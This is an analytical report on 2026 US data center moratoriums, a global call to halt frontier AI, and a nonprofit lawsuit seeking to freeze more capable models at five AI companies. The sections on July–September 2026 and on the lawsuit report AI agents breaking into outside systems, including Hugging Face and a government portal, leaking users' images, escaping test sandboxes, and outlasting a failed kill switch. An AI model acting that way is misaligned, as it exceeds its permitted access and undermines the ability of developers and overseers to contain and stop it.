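More than 100 American communities had data center moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). Later that year, an official at Food & Water Watch said there were several hundred, in Savage Minds' *Data Centres Are Everywhere*. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 400 moratoriums would cover about 1 percent of them, though probably a larger share of the places where developers want to build.

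Maine's legislature passed the first statewide freeze, but the governor vetoed it in April. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, but state officials would still decide on completed permit applications. More than 12 gigawatts of data centers and other very large users were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Many of those projects might never have been built even without the pause.

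On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerated in reporting that the winning side had banned or halted construction everywhere. Many measures applied only to projects above 25 megawatts or for only 180 days. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

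The opposition was still broad. Voters in two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans with 76 and 77 percent in favor. Local opponents had already disrupted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first four months of the year, according to Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*. These figures can include projects that were only briefly delayed, so they do not show how much computing power the country lost.

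### What a halt would do to frontier training

The table shows how long one site would need to train a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, and a model using ten times as many. The figures are based on 2.5 × 10^17 useful operations a second per megawatt, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2022.

| Power of the site | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
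|---|---|---|
| 25 megawatts | 185 days | About 5 years |
| 50 megawatts | 93 days | About 2.5 years |
| 500 megawatts | 9 days | 93 days |

A site just under New York's limit could therefore train a model at the SB 1047 threshold in about three months. The larger model would be impractical to train there, so the limit would affect the biggest new projects. But frontier companies already have large sites, and no moratorium in the table below would close them.

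| Halt | What it covers | What a frontier developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's pause, until July 2025 | New data center connections to one utility's grid | Generate its own power or build elsewhere |
| Typical local cap of November 2026 | Larger new sites in one community | Build in another community |
| New York's order | New permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Build in another state |
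| Food & Water Watch's demand | Approval and construction of new data centers nationwide | Re-equip existing sites or build abroad |
| Sanders's bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers nationwide | Use existing sites as they are |

Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts and uses 300 for training and 700 for customers. It plans to double both within a year and then train a model for 90 days on 600 megawatts. If a national moratorium stops it from building, it can run the same training for 180 days on 300 megawatts, so the model arrives about three months late. It could avoid that delay by taking 300 megawatts from its customers, or by replacing its training chips with ones that do twice as much work for the same power.

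A long halt would delay training more. If the company had planned to double its capacity every year for three years, it would have had 2,400 megawatts for training by the end. A 90-day run at that scale would take 720 days on the original 300 megawatts, or 216 days if the company stopped serving customers and used all its capacity for training. Better chips would shorten both times unless the halt also covered upgrades.

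Developers can escape a local halt more easily than a national one. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved a project across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably send investment elsewhere. A national halt could push construction abroad instead.

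A pause on grid connections also doesn't cover data centers that generate their own power. The developer of the Stratos project in Utah plans to generate all its power from gas on the site and never connect to the local grid, according to *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against moratoriums. If Ireland had stopped new electricity connections, as Friends of the Earth asked, developers would have had a reason to do the same, unless other rules prevented it. The result could have been more gas plants and no fewer data centers. New York's order leaves less of a gap because it works through environmental permits.

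Senator Bernie Sanders tried to close most of these gaps with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in the US Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would cover sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, wherever their power comes from, and would stop upgrades. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Developers abroad could still use chips that the United States does not control, and American companies could keep training models in their existing data centers.

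### A route to AI limits or a separate cause

Some opponents of a moratorium agree that it would limit AI. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," Koopman and Frazier wrote in *The problem with pausing data centers*, arguing that advanced models depend on computing power. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI could accept this reasoning and support a moratorium because of it. A moratorium would also avoid a problem with the 2023 pause letter, since inspectors can find a construction site without having to agree on how powerful a model is.

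Sanders's moratorium bill cites both the pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The halt to data center construction would end only after Congress required the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, and also protected workers, electricity customers and the environment.

The environmental groups set different conditions. In its letter, Food & Water Watch mentioned lost jobs and the concentration of economic power, but it asked for a halt to data center construction until regulations protected communities, families, the environment and public health. A company that paid for its own solar power, recycled its cooling water and compensated its neighbors might satisfy most of those conditions and then be free to train any model. The moratorium on frontier AI proposed in September 2026 would stop that company from training frontier models. It would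 also stop such training in existing data centers, which a construction halt would not affect.

The two demands also cover different facilities. *Pausing isn't policy*, in Asterisk, points out that Sanders's definition would include some ordinary cloud computing centers. It also argues that opposition to local construction was the real motive, because Sanders's statement put the environment and electricity prices first and AI safety last. But the bill's findings begin with warnings about AI, and its first condition for lifting the moratorium is federal approval of AI products.

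Some people who want a treaty on superintelligence fear that the moratorium will tie their cause to left-wing politics and to what they consider weak complaints about water. The moratorium's sponsors in Congress are on the left, but local opposition to data centers extends well beyond it. In a September poll, 55 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*.

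That essay also contains the clearest link between the two demands from the environmental side. Written by members of a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, it asked Democrats to support both a data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence. It argued that supporting both would help them in elections because Americans worried about AI safety as well as pollution. This argument did not depend on showing that fewer data centers would prevent superintelligence.

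Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth have criticized what AI does, but on other grounds. In August 2026, Greenpeace USA (2026) argued that AI tools that make fossil fuel companies more productive were an even bigger climate threat than data centers. Companies could run these tools in existing data centers, so a construction halt would do little to limit them. Friends of the Earth in the United States objects to chatbot disinformation as well as the industry's use of gas and water.

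At least two organizations have supported both a data center moratorium and a prohibition on superintelligence. Progressive Democrats of America, a political group, signed the December 2025 letter and endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes the prohibition. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network also endorsed the declaration, and its co-director, Rania Masri, spoke for the data center coalition when it started in June. She talked about land, water, health and corporate subsidies, and did not present the moratorium as a way to stop superintelligence.

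## The call for a global moratorium, September 2026

The environmental groups that wanted to stop data center construction would have let companies keep training models in their existing buildings. On 29 September 2026, other organizations asked governments to stop the training as well. In the previous eleven weeks, AI companies had lost control of some of their systems, and several of their leaders had said that development was moving too fast.

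### July to September 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. OpenAI paused its testing while it strengthened its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models. On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* noted that they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

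By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had joined OpenAI in confirming that models had escaped test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without authorization in June.

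In early September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping human control. A colleague who stayed publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for companies to give outside evaluators permanent access and agree on common safety standards, and for democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown, but none of them proposed stopping.

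Two days later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI companies. He warned that AI endangered every human right, from life and food to privacy and health, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. He asked companies to monitor their models' behavior automatically, share what they learned from safety incidents, and check their work for human rights abuses. On 7 September he had already called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and for countries to agree on red lines, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*.

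### What the signatories asked for

Media Rights Agenda introduced the call of 29 September as a joint statement by members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups, together with other organizations and individuals. It did not name a lead organization. The signatories said they worked on digital rights, labor rights, corporate accountability, racial and gender justice, education, the environment and civil liberties.

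Some of the September signatories had probably worked together before. As evidence of their record, they linked to a joint statement on AI in warfare that Access Now had published in June. They now wanted "frontier" models themselves stopped. The June signatories had wanted companies to stop supplying AI for military targeting, and mentioned the training of such models only as one link in the supply chain, according to Access Now's *AI Action Summit*.

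They demanded that governments impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They also demanded that companies stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, and that investors pause their financing, disclose how much they had already invested, and press the companies they owned to stop. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions.

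| Condition | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Independent certification | Assessment of each advanced model against international safety and human rights standards before release, including its containment and shutdown mechanisms |
| Transparency | Disclosure of spending on development and safety, and of serious incidents and failed tests |
| Due diligence | Prevention of human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives |
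| Prohibition of dangerous capabilities | A ban on systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it |
| Controls in critical sectors | Strict limits on the use of AI in areas such as health and finance |

The first condition amounts to a license for release. A regulator cannot assess a model that nobody may build, so the condition must mean that a working assessment system has to exist before development resumes. The fourth condition is a ban that would continue after the moratorium ends.

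The other three conditions extend well beyond frontier models. Governments that had built that system, banned uncontrollable capabilities and verified that companies could contain their models would still have to keep the moratorium in place if they had not agreed on rules for AI in hospitals. This breadth helps a coalition whose members work on many subjects, because each can find its own concern in the text. A government that dislikes the demand also has more reasons to call it impossible.

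The call was stricter than what the Future of Life Institute, the dedicated organization behind the 2023 pause letter, had requested five days earlier. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, wrote that every country should license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improvement. Under this proposal, companies that satisfied the regulator could have kept working. A country could also start on its own by excluding companies that failed to comply from its market, whereas a global moratorium requires at least the governments that host the leading companies to take part.

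Despite the call for a moratorium, investors bought Anthropic shares in mid-November in the largest initial share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### Where the best-known groups stand

The Business and Human Rights Centre's headline about the call gives the number of signatories but no names, and Media Rights Agenda's introduction mentions no famous signatory. Organizers would probably have advertised a signature from Human Rights Watch, but the lack of such publicity is weak evidence about any particular group. The table therefore shows each group's minimum step on the scale of adoption, based on the words or actions listed, and a group may have signed or said more.

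| Organization | Closest public position | Date | Minimum step on frontier AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Sought treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons; called the weaker UN outcome "disappointing" | November 2026 | 0 |
| Amnesty International | Said some generative AI relies on "mass invasions of privacy by design" | 28 May 2026 | 1 |
| Greenpeace | Petitioned for a freeze on new "mega data centres" | 2026 | 0 |
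| Oxfam | Not known | | 0 |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Warned that a federal bill could cost states their AI safety laws | June 2026 | 0 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Told California senators that assessing risks "is good practice and should be standard", but criticized SB 1047 | March 2024 | 1 |
| Business and Human Rights Centre | Published the call, then an opinion piece in favor of a moratorium | 30 September 2026 | 1 |

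Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace and the American Civil Liberties Union had all made demands about AI, but these concerned weapons, buildings or state powers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's comments were mostly critical, but it is at step 1 because the scale measures involvement, not agreement.

The Business and Human Rights Centre may belong at step 2 or higher. The day after the call, it published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. But the Centre publishes opinion pieces from across its movement, so the title may reflect one writer's view.

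Amnesty had come closest to making its own argument against building the models. On 5 May 2026 it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about military uses of their products, its first correspondence with either company on the subject. OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the exchange as *Global* (2026). On 28 May, in *Unlawful by design* (2026), Amnesty argued that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, the mass copying of material from websites, violate human rights law through their design and development as well as their use. In June it published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), whose signatories asked companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain".

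In Amnesty's view, companies violate people's right to privacy when they take their data to build a model. Amnesty can therefore point to existing victims, but privacy is an awkward basis for limiting the most powerful models in particular. A small chatbot trained on scraped data would be just as unlawful, and a company that paid for all its data could still build something far more dangerous.

### What had changed since 2023

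In 2023, frontier AI compared badly with killer robots on five traits: a clear object to ban, a law to build on, a forum, a coalition and credible messengers. By autumn 2026, the messengers had changed most. The people warning about frontier AI now included the UN's most senior human rights official and an engineer who had given up his job. In 2023, the companies' executives had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that committed them to nothing, but in 2026 several publicly accepted that the industry should slow down.

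The incidents also strengthened the case for limiting frontier AI by tying harm more directly to developers. Until then, the case had been about as strong on this point as the one against killer robots. In 2023 critics expected that other people's choices would often come between a model and the harm. In the Hugging Face incident no customer had misused the product, so the blame fell directly on the developer. The victims were still mostly organizations, though OpenAI's agents also leaked users' images onto other websites, according to Fladgate. Nobody had a photograph of an injured person. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) said the evidence had shifted from extrapolation to incident reports.

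Experts still disagreed about what the incidents proved. At a conference in New York on 25 September, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, two dedicated organizations, said the world had avoided a major catastrophe either by luck or because the models were pursuing narrow goals, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, better containment would be enough and a moratorium would be excessive. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, took a middle position on 13 October. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and register incidents, and wanted companies to start by disconnecting frontier models from outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

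Türk's letter partly supplied the legal basis that had been missing. He named the rights at stake and asked governments to base their rules for frontier models on international human rights law, so a human rights group could now treat the subject as part of its existing work. According to *ΟΗΕ*, from the Greek outlet Newsbeast, he also considered corporate self-regulation insufficient and thought no company should decide alone which risks the world accepts. Two weeks later, the signatories wrote that a few companies must not determine "what level of danger the public should accept". The resemblance may be a coincidence, since critics of the industry had often made this point. But Türk did not ask for a moratorium, so a cautious organization could adopt his position without endorsing the call.

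The forum for negotiating limits had improved less. The General Assembly and the Security Council both discussed frontier AI in September, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, but no UN body was negotiating a limit. President Trump rejected any international scheme, and the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the EU's existing AI Act could handle rogue systems. Governments can still act without a treaty. Earlier in 2026 the United States cited national security to block the release of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, and both companies complied until officials reversed the orders, according to CNA.

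It was still unclear what a ban would cover, because the signatories' definition depends on a model's potential to cause severe or widespread harm. Their coalition was new and apparently had no member with Human Rights Watch's experience of winning treaties.

### Present harm and the companies' interests

Critics of the 2023 pause letter had complained that its signatories ignored people AI was already hurting. The philosopher Émile Torres said it contained "nothing about social justice" and pointed to the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who had reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

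The complaint returned in September 2026, now aimed mainly at the companies. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said people were "once again" talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI that already helps kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies were using safety to keep out smaller competitors before going public. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called himself "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and exemptions from competition law. Amodei had requested such exemptions so that companies could coordinate on safety.

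The signatories of the moratorium call tried to address both future and present dangers. They cited experts' warnings of an existential threat, and under the words "The harms are already here" they listed fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Their demand for a halt to deployment and sale fits that list better than a pause on training would have, because it would withdraw the most advanced products. But it would do little about fraud or surveillance that relies on older, weaker software.

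The signatories also had an answer to the charge that they were helping the companies. A licensing requirement can protect a rich company from poorer rivals, but a company gains nothing from a ban on selling its main product. They treated the executives' warnings as an admission, then complained that after each one "companies return to accelerated development". The charge therefore applies much more to Amodei's proposals than to theirs. It could still apply to the public debate as a whole if journalists and legislators remember the word "apocalypse" but forget the concerns about jobs.

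Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety organization, fears extinction but distrusted the companies. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real limits.

### The companies' own calls for limits

The executives' statements probably helped the organizers in September. Near the start of their text, the signatories called the developers' change of mind "a significant admission", and the call appeared 17 days after Amodei's essay. An advocate who wanted her board to support a moratorium no longer had to prove the fear was respectable. But the incidents, Coxon's resignation and Türk's letter came in the same few weeks, so it is impossible to isolate the essay's effect.

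The companies returned to the subject on 30 November, when Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use their latest models to train new ones. He said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

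Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted. The waiting period could do more, depending on how companies responded. Suppose a company takes four months to develop each model and uses its newest one throughout the work. If it stopped work for 90 days, the cycle would grow to about seven months. If it instead began at once with its older model and switched to the new one for the last month, that would limit self-improvement but might delay the next release only slightly.

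Amodei's proposal also reverses the moratorium's default. It would let companies continue until an official decides that a particular model is too dangerous, and the government would have to show why, whereas the moratorium would stop companies until they have shown that the safeguards work.

These statements came two months after the call and 18 days after Public Citizen and its partners sued, so they cannot have prompted either. Their effect on groups that had not yet chosen a position is harder to judge, but they may well have made those groups less likely to endorse a moratorium. Under Stroup and Wong's theory, prominent organizations prefer demands that several audiences can accept. The head of a frontier company now supported a temporary halt at the government's discretion, so a large NGO could back one and sound serious about the danger without endorsing a moratorium. Conrad Stosz,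 who used to lead the US government's office for testing AI models, noted in September that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that office and wanted to choose their own evaluators. A group that adopted the companies' proposals unchanged would have to defend that choice to its members.

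## Public Citizen's campaign against AI companies, 2023–2026

Public Citizen attacked the AI companies' warnings in August 2026 and sued five of the companies in November. Ralph Nader, whose criticism of American carmakers had helped bring about federal safety rules, founded the group in 1971. It has hundreds of thousands of members and supporters and takes no money from companies or governments. Its staff lobby Congress, write reports and petition agencies, and it has had its own litigation group since 1972. Its lawyers have sometimes opposed regulation. In 1976 they persuaded the Supreme Court that Virginia could not ban pharmacists from advertising drug prices, a ruling that extended the First Amendment to commercial advertising.

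### One company or product at a time

Public Citizen held a Capitol Hill briefing on civil rights with the ACLU and others in September 2023. In 2024 it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review whether OpenAI still deserved its nonprofit status, and it wrote to him again after Elon Musk sued the company. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* repeated Musk's charge that OpenAI had stopped disclosing how it trained its models. Attorneys general supervise charities, so Bonta could have acted without a new AI law.

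In September 2025 Public Citizen urged Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to reject a plan that would give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit business. Neither blocked the restructuring, which OpenAI completed the next month.

Public Citizen also objected to particular products. In August 2025 a coalition asked the White House budget office to keep federal agencies from adopting Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Public Citizen repeated the request in October, citing inaccuracy and bias. In November it demanded that OpenAI withdraw its video generator, Sora 2. Until 2026 this was the closest it came to demanding a limit on frontier AI, though OpenAI could have complied and still trained larger models.

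Meanwhile, Public Citizen drafted model state laws on chatbots for children and on insurers' use of AI to decide what care to cover. A federal ban on state AI laws would have made these useless, so the group campaigned against one and published a report that put the technology industry's political spending at $1.1 billion.

| Date | What Public Citizen wanted | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | An investigation of OpenAI's nonprofit status | California's attorney general |
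| August 2025 | No federal use of Grok | White House budget office |
| September 2025 | Rejection of OpenAI's restructuring plan | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| November 2025 | Withdrawal of Sora 2 | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Rejection of the Great American AI Act | Congress |
| November 2026 | A freeze on more capable models at five companies | A San Francisco judge |

Each of these demands, except the bill in Congress, went to a person or office that could grant it alone. None required an agreement between governments.

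Other consumer and child-safety groups also concentrated on existing products. According to Demand Progress, the Consumer Federation of America signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act. In March 2026, EPIC joined child-safety groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot initiative on children and AI (EPIC 2026). They thought its protections were too narrow and objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

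Tech Justice Law has taken up similar cases. In May 2026 it helped parents sue OpenAI over their son's fatal overdose, which the parents blamed on medical advice from ChatGPT, according to the group's *Ensuring AI Safety*. A court can decide such a claim in the usual way, by asking what the product did and whether it caused the death. Even a complete victory might change only how a chatbot answers questions about drugs.

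### From oversight to a freeze

Public Citizen had begun to mention extinction by February 2026. *Generative Influence*, its report on lobbying (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), opened with Geoffrey Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Tanglis and O'Grady found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI. A month later Public Citizen endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including its prohibition on superintelligence.

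After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's federal policy on AI, said the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight" (Public Citizen). In August dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI cyberattacks. They wanted governments to fund cyber defense and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Branch objected that this would enrich the companies that had created the danger.

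Branch had a point, since the companies would sell much of the defensive AI. But hospitals would need protection even if every company stopped work, because dangerous models already existed. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, he asked for binding rules, independent oversight and accountability, but not for a halt.

State governments had asked courts for similar orders before Public Citizen did. Florida filed its motion against OpenAI in September. In October eight states sued the company, and Hindustan Times reported that they wanted it barred from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they shared human values. In November, Public Citizen extended this kind of request to four more companies.

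### The suit of 12 November

Public Citizen's fellow plaintiffs are Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI, a dedicated AI organization. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) counted seven legal entities among the defendants. Since an injunction mainly binds the parties to a case, suing several of a company's entities makes it harder for the company to move the work to an affiliate.

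The groups make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). The law protects the public as well as competitors, and it forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Plaintiffs can also use it to enforce other laws that a company has broken. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to stop the practice but cannot award damages.

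The plaintiffs therefore need no statute on frontier AI. According to Athrappully (2026), they argue that the companies have violated existing state policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorized access.

A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, such as clean air or the use of a road. The plaintiffs point to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. They add that the companies expect more capable models to be more dangerous and admit that they cannot reliably control them. They conclude that continuing to build such models unreasonably threatens public health and property. The companies could reply that no employee ordered the break-ins, but a California law bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

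Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quoted a filing, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's most capable current model. They also want the judge to stop AI systems from autonomously directing research into such models. The companies could keep selling what they already have.

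Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which set a single ceiling at GPT-4, this order would set a separate one for each defendant. Like the pause, it would need an agreed test. If one company's best model scored 60 on that test and another's scored 50, the second company could not build a model that scored 55, even though its rival already sold a better one. The order would therefore protect the leader from the other four defendants, while a company that was not a defendant could pass all five.

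### Whether a judge could grant it

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Earlier cases suggest what the companies' defenses might be.

They will probably begin with standing, the right to sue. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. Swenson reported that the four groups claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit itself does not count.

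Public Citizen can make this argument more easily than the Alliance for Secure AI, which was founded to work on AI, because Public Citizen has long-standing work on other subjects that it might have put aside. The case can go ahead if one plaintiff qualifies, so an established NGO's other work may help a dedicated AI group that sues alongside it.

The choice of a state court also matters. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled against doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug, saying an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" in federal court. The AI companies would presumably prefer that rule, but a company sued in its home state usually cannot move the case to federal court unless the claim depends on federal law, and four of the five have their headquarters in California.

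Proving the nuisance will be harder, because courts generally want evidence that harm is probable before they act against a future nuisance. According to Swenson, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That is below the better-than-even probability a civil plaintiff normally has to show, and Amodei was talking about AI in general, not Anthropic's next model.

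The plaintiffs can answer that nuisance law also weighs how serious a harm would be against the usefulness of the activity, and a judge would hardly let a chemical plant run on those odds. They can also rely on the break-ins, which have already happened, but those alone might justify only an order for better containment. To get a freeze, the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge about harms that have not yet occurred.

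The precedents are mixed. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for the cost of removing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Governments brought both cases, as well as the closest recent parallel, in which San Francisco's city attorney sued 11 food companies under both the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Mealey's *'Ultra-Processed Food' Makers Follow Big Tobacco's Playbook, California Says* (2025).

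Private plaintiffs can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way. The four groups may avoid that rule by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but the companies will surely call this an evasion. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier private suit in Hawaii that made the nuisance argument against ChatGPT.

The companies can also argue that legislators should decide whether to freeze development. California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to decide complex policy questions. A court-ordered freeze would be far stricter than SB 53, or even SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

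Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, said the groups were asking the court "to apply existing law" (Public Citizen). They have some legal support, since a statute protects a company from an unfair competition claim only if the statute actually permits the conduct, and SB 53 does not permit a company to build a model it cannot control. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, went too far when he called it "patently illegal" to sell products known to be unsafe "in any respect", because companies lawfully sell cars, knives and medicines known to be dangerous.

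As with licensing, the companies' speech defense is weaker against a halt to training than against a ban on publishing model weights, and courts have not settled the question. In July 2026 xAI argued that the First Amendment protected it from a Minnesota ban on software that makes realistic nude images from photographs. A judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Public Citizen's victory over the pharmacy rules would not help the companies much, because the ruling protected advertising and still let states regulate the drugs.

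Even if a judge agreed with the plaintiffs, they might not get an injunction before trial, because in California the winner must normally guarantee to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new*, so the companies could claim losses far beyond anything four nonprofits could guarantee. The judge has discretion over the amount. A city attorney or the state attorney general could bring the same claim without giving the guarantee or showing a loss of their own.

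No ruling on the request had become public by early December 2026. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so even a company that received it on the day of filing could wait until mid-December.

### Why a consumer group sued

Public Citizen was used to confronting companies, and a lawsuit fits that work. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty on killer robots still depends on consensus at the UN, whereas one judge could freeze development at five companies without their consent. The companies would certainly appeal, and developers elsewhere could carry on.

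Public Citizen's litigators probably helped it judge whether the case was worth bringing, but a group without litigators could also have hired Platkin, who filed it. He is a former attorney general of New Jersey with his own law firm, and in March 2026 he had sued OpenAI in the same court on behalf of a woman who blamed ChatGPT for her delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

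Public Citizen already had its lawyers and the Unfair Competition Law in 2023, so neither explains why it waited until 2026 to go to court. The break-ins and the executives' admissions explain the timing better, because they gave the plaintiffs evidence that nobody had when the pause letter appeared.

There is little sign yet that other groups treat Public Citizen as a gatekeeper on frontier AI. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the case's name as *Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic et al.*, so Public Citizen is not the first plaintiff. The fund's founder, Phil Aroneanu, who helped start the climate group 350.org, may have recruited Public Citizen. Public Citizen signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act, but Demand Progress organized it. The Consumer Federation of America also signed the letter but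 did not join the suit.

Three weeks is too short to judge. Other groups also cannot join a lawsuit as members, though they can file briefs in support. If consumer groups that had never asked for limits on frontier AI do so in 2027 and say the suit persuaded them, Public Citizen will look more like the hub Carpenter describes.
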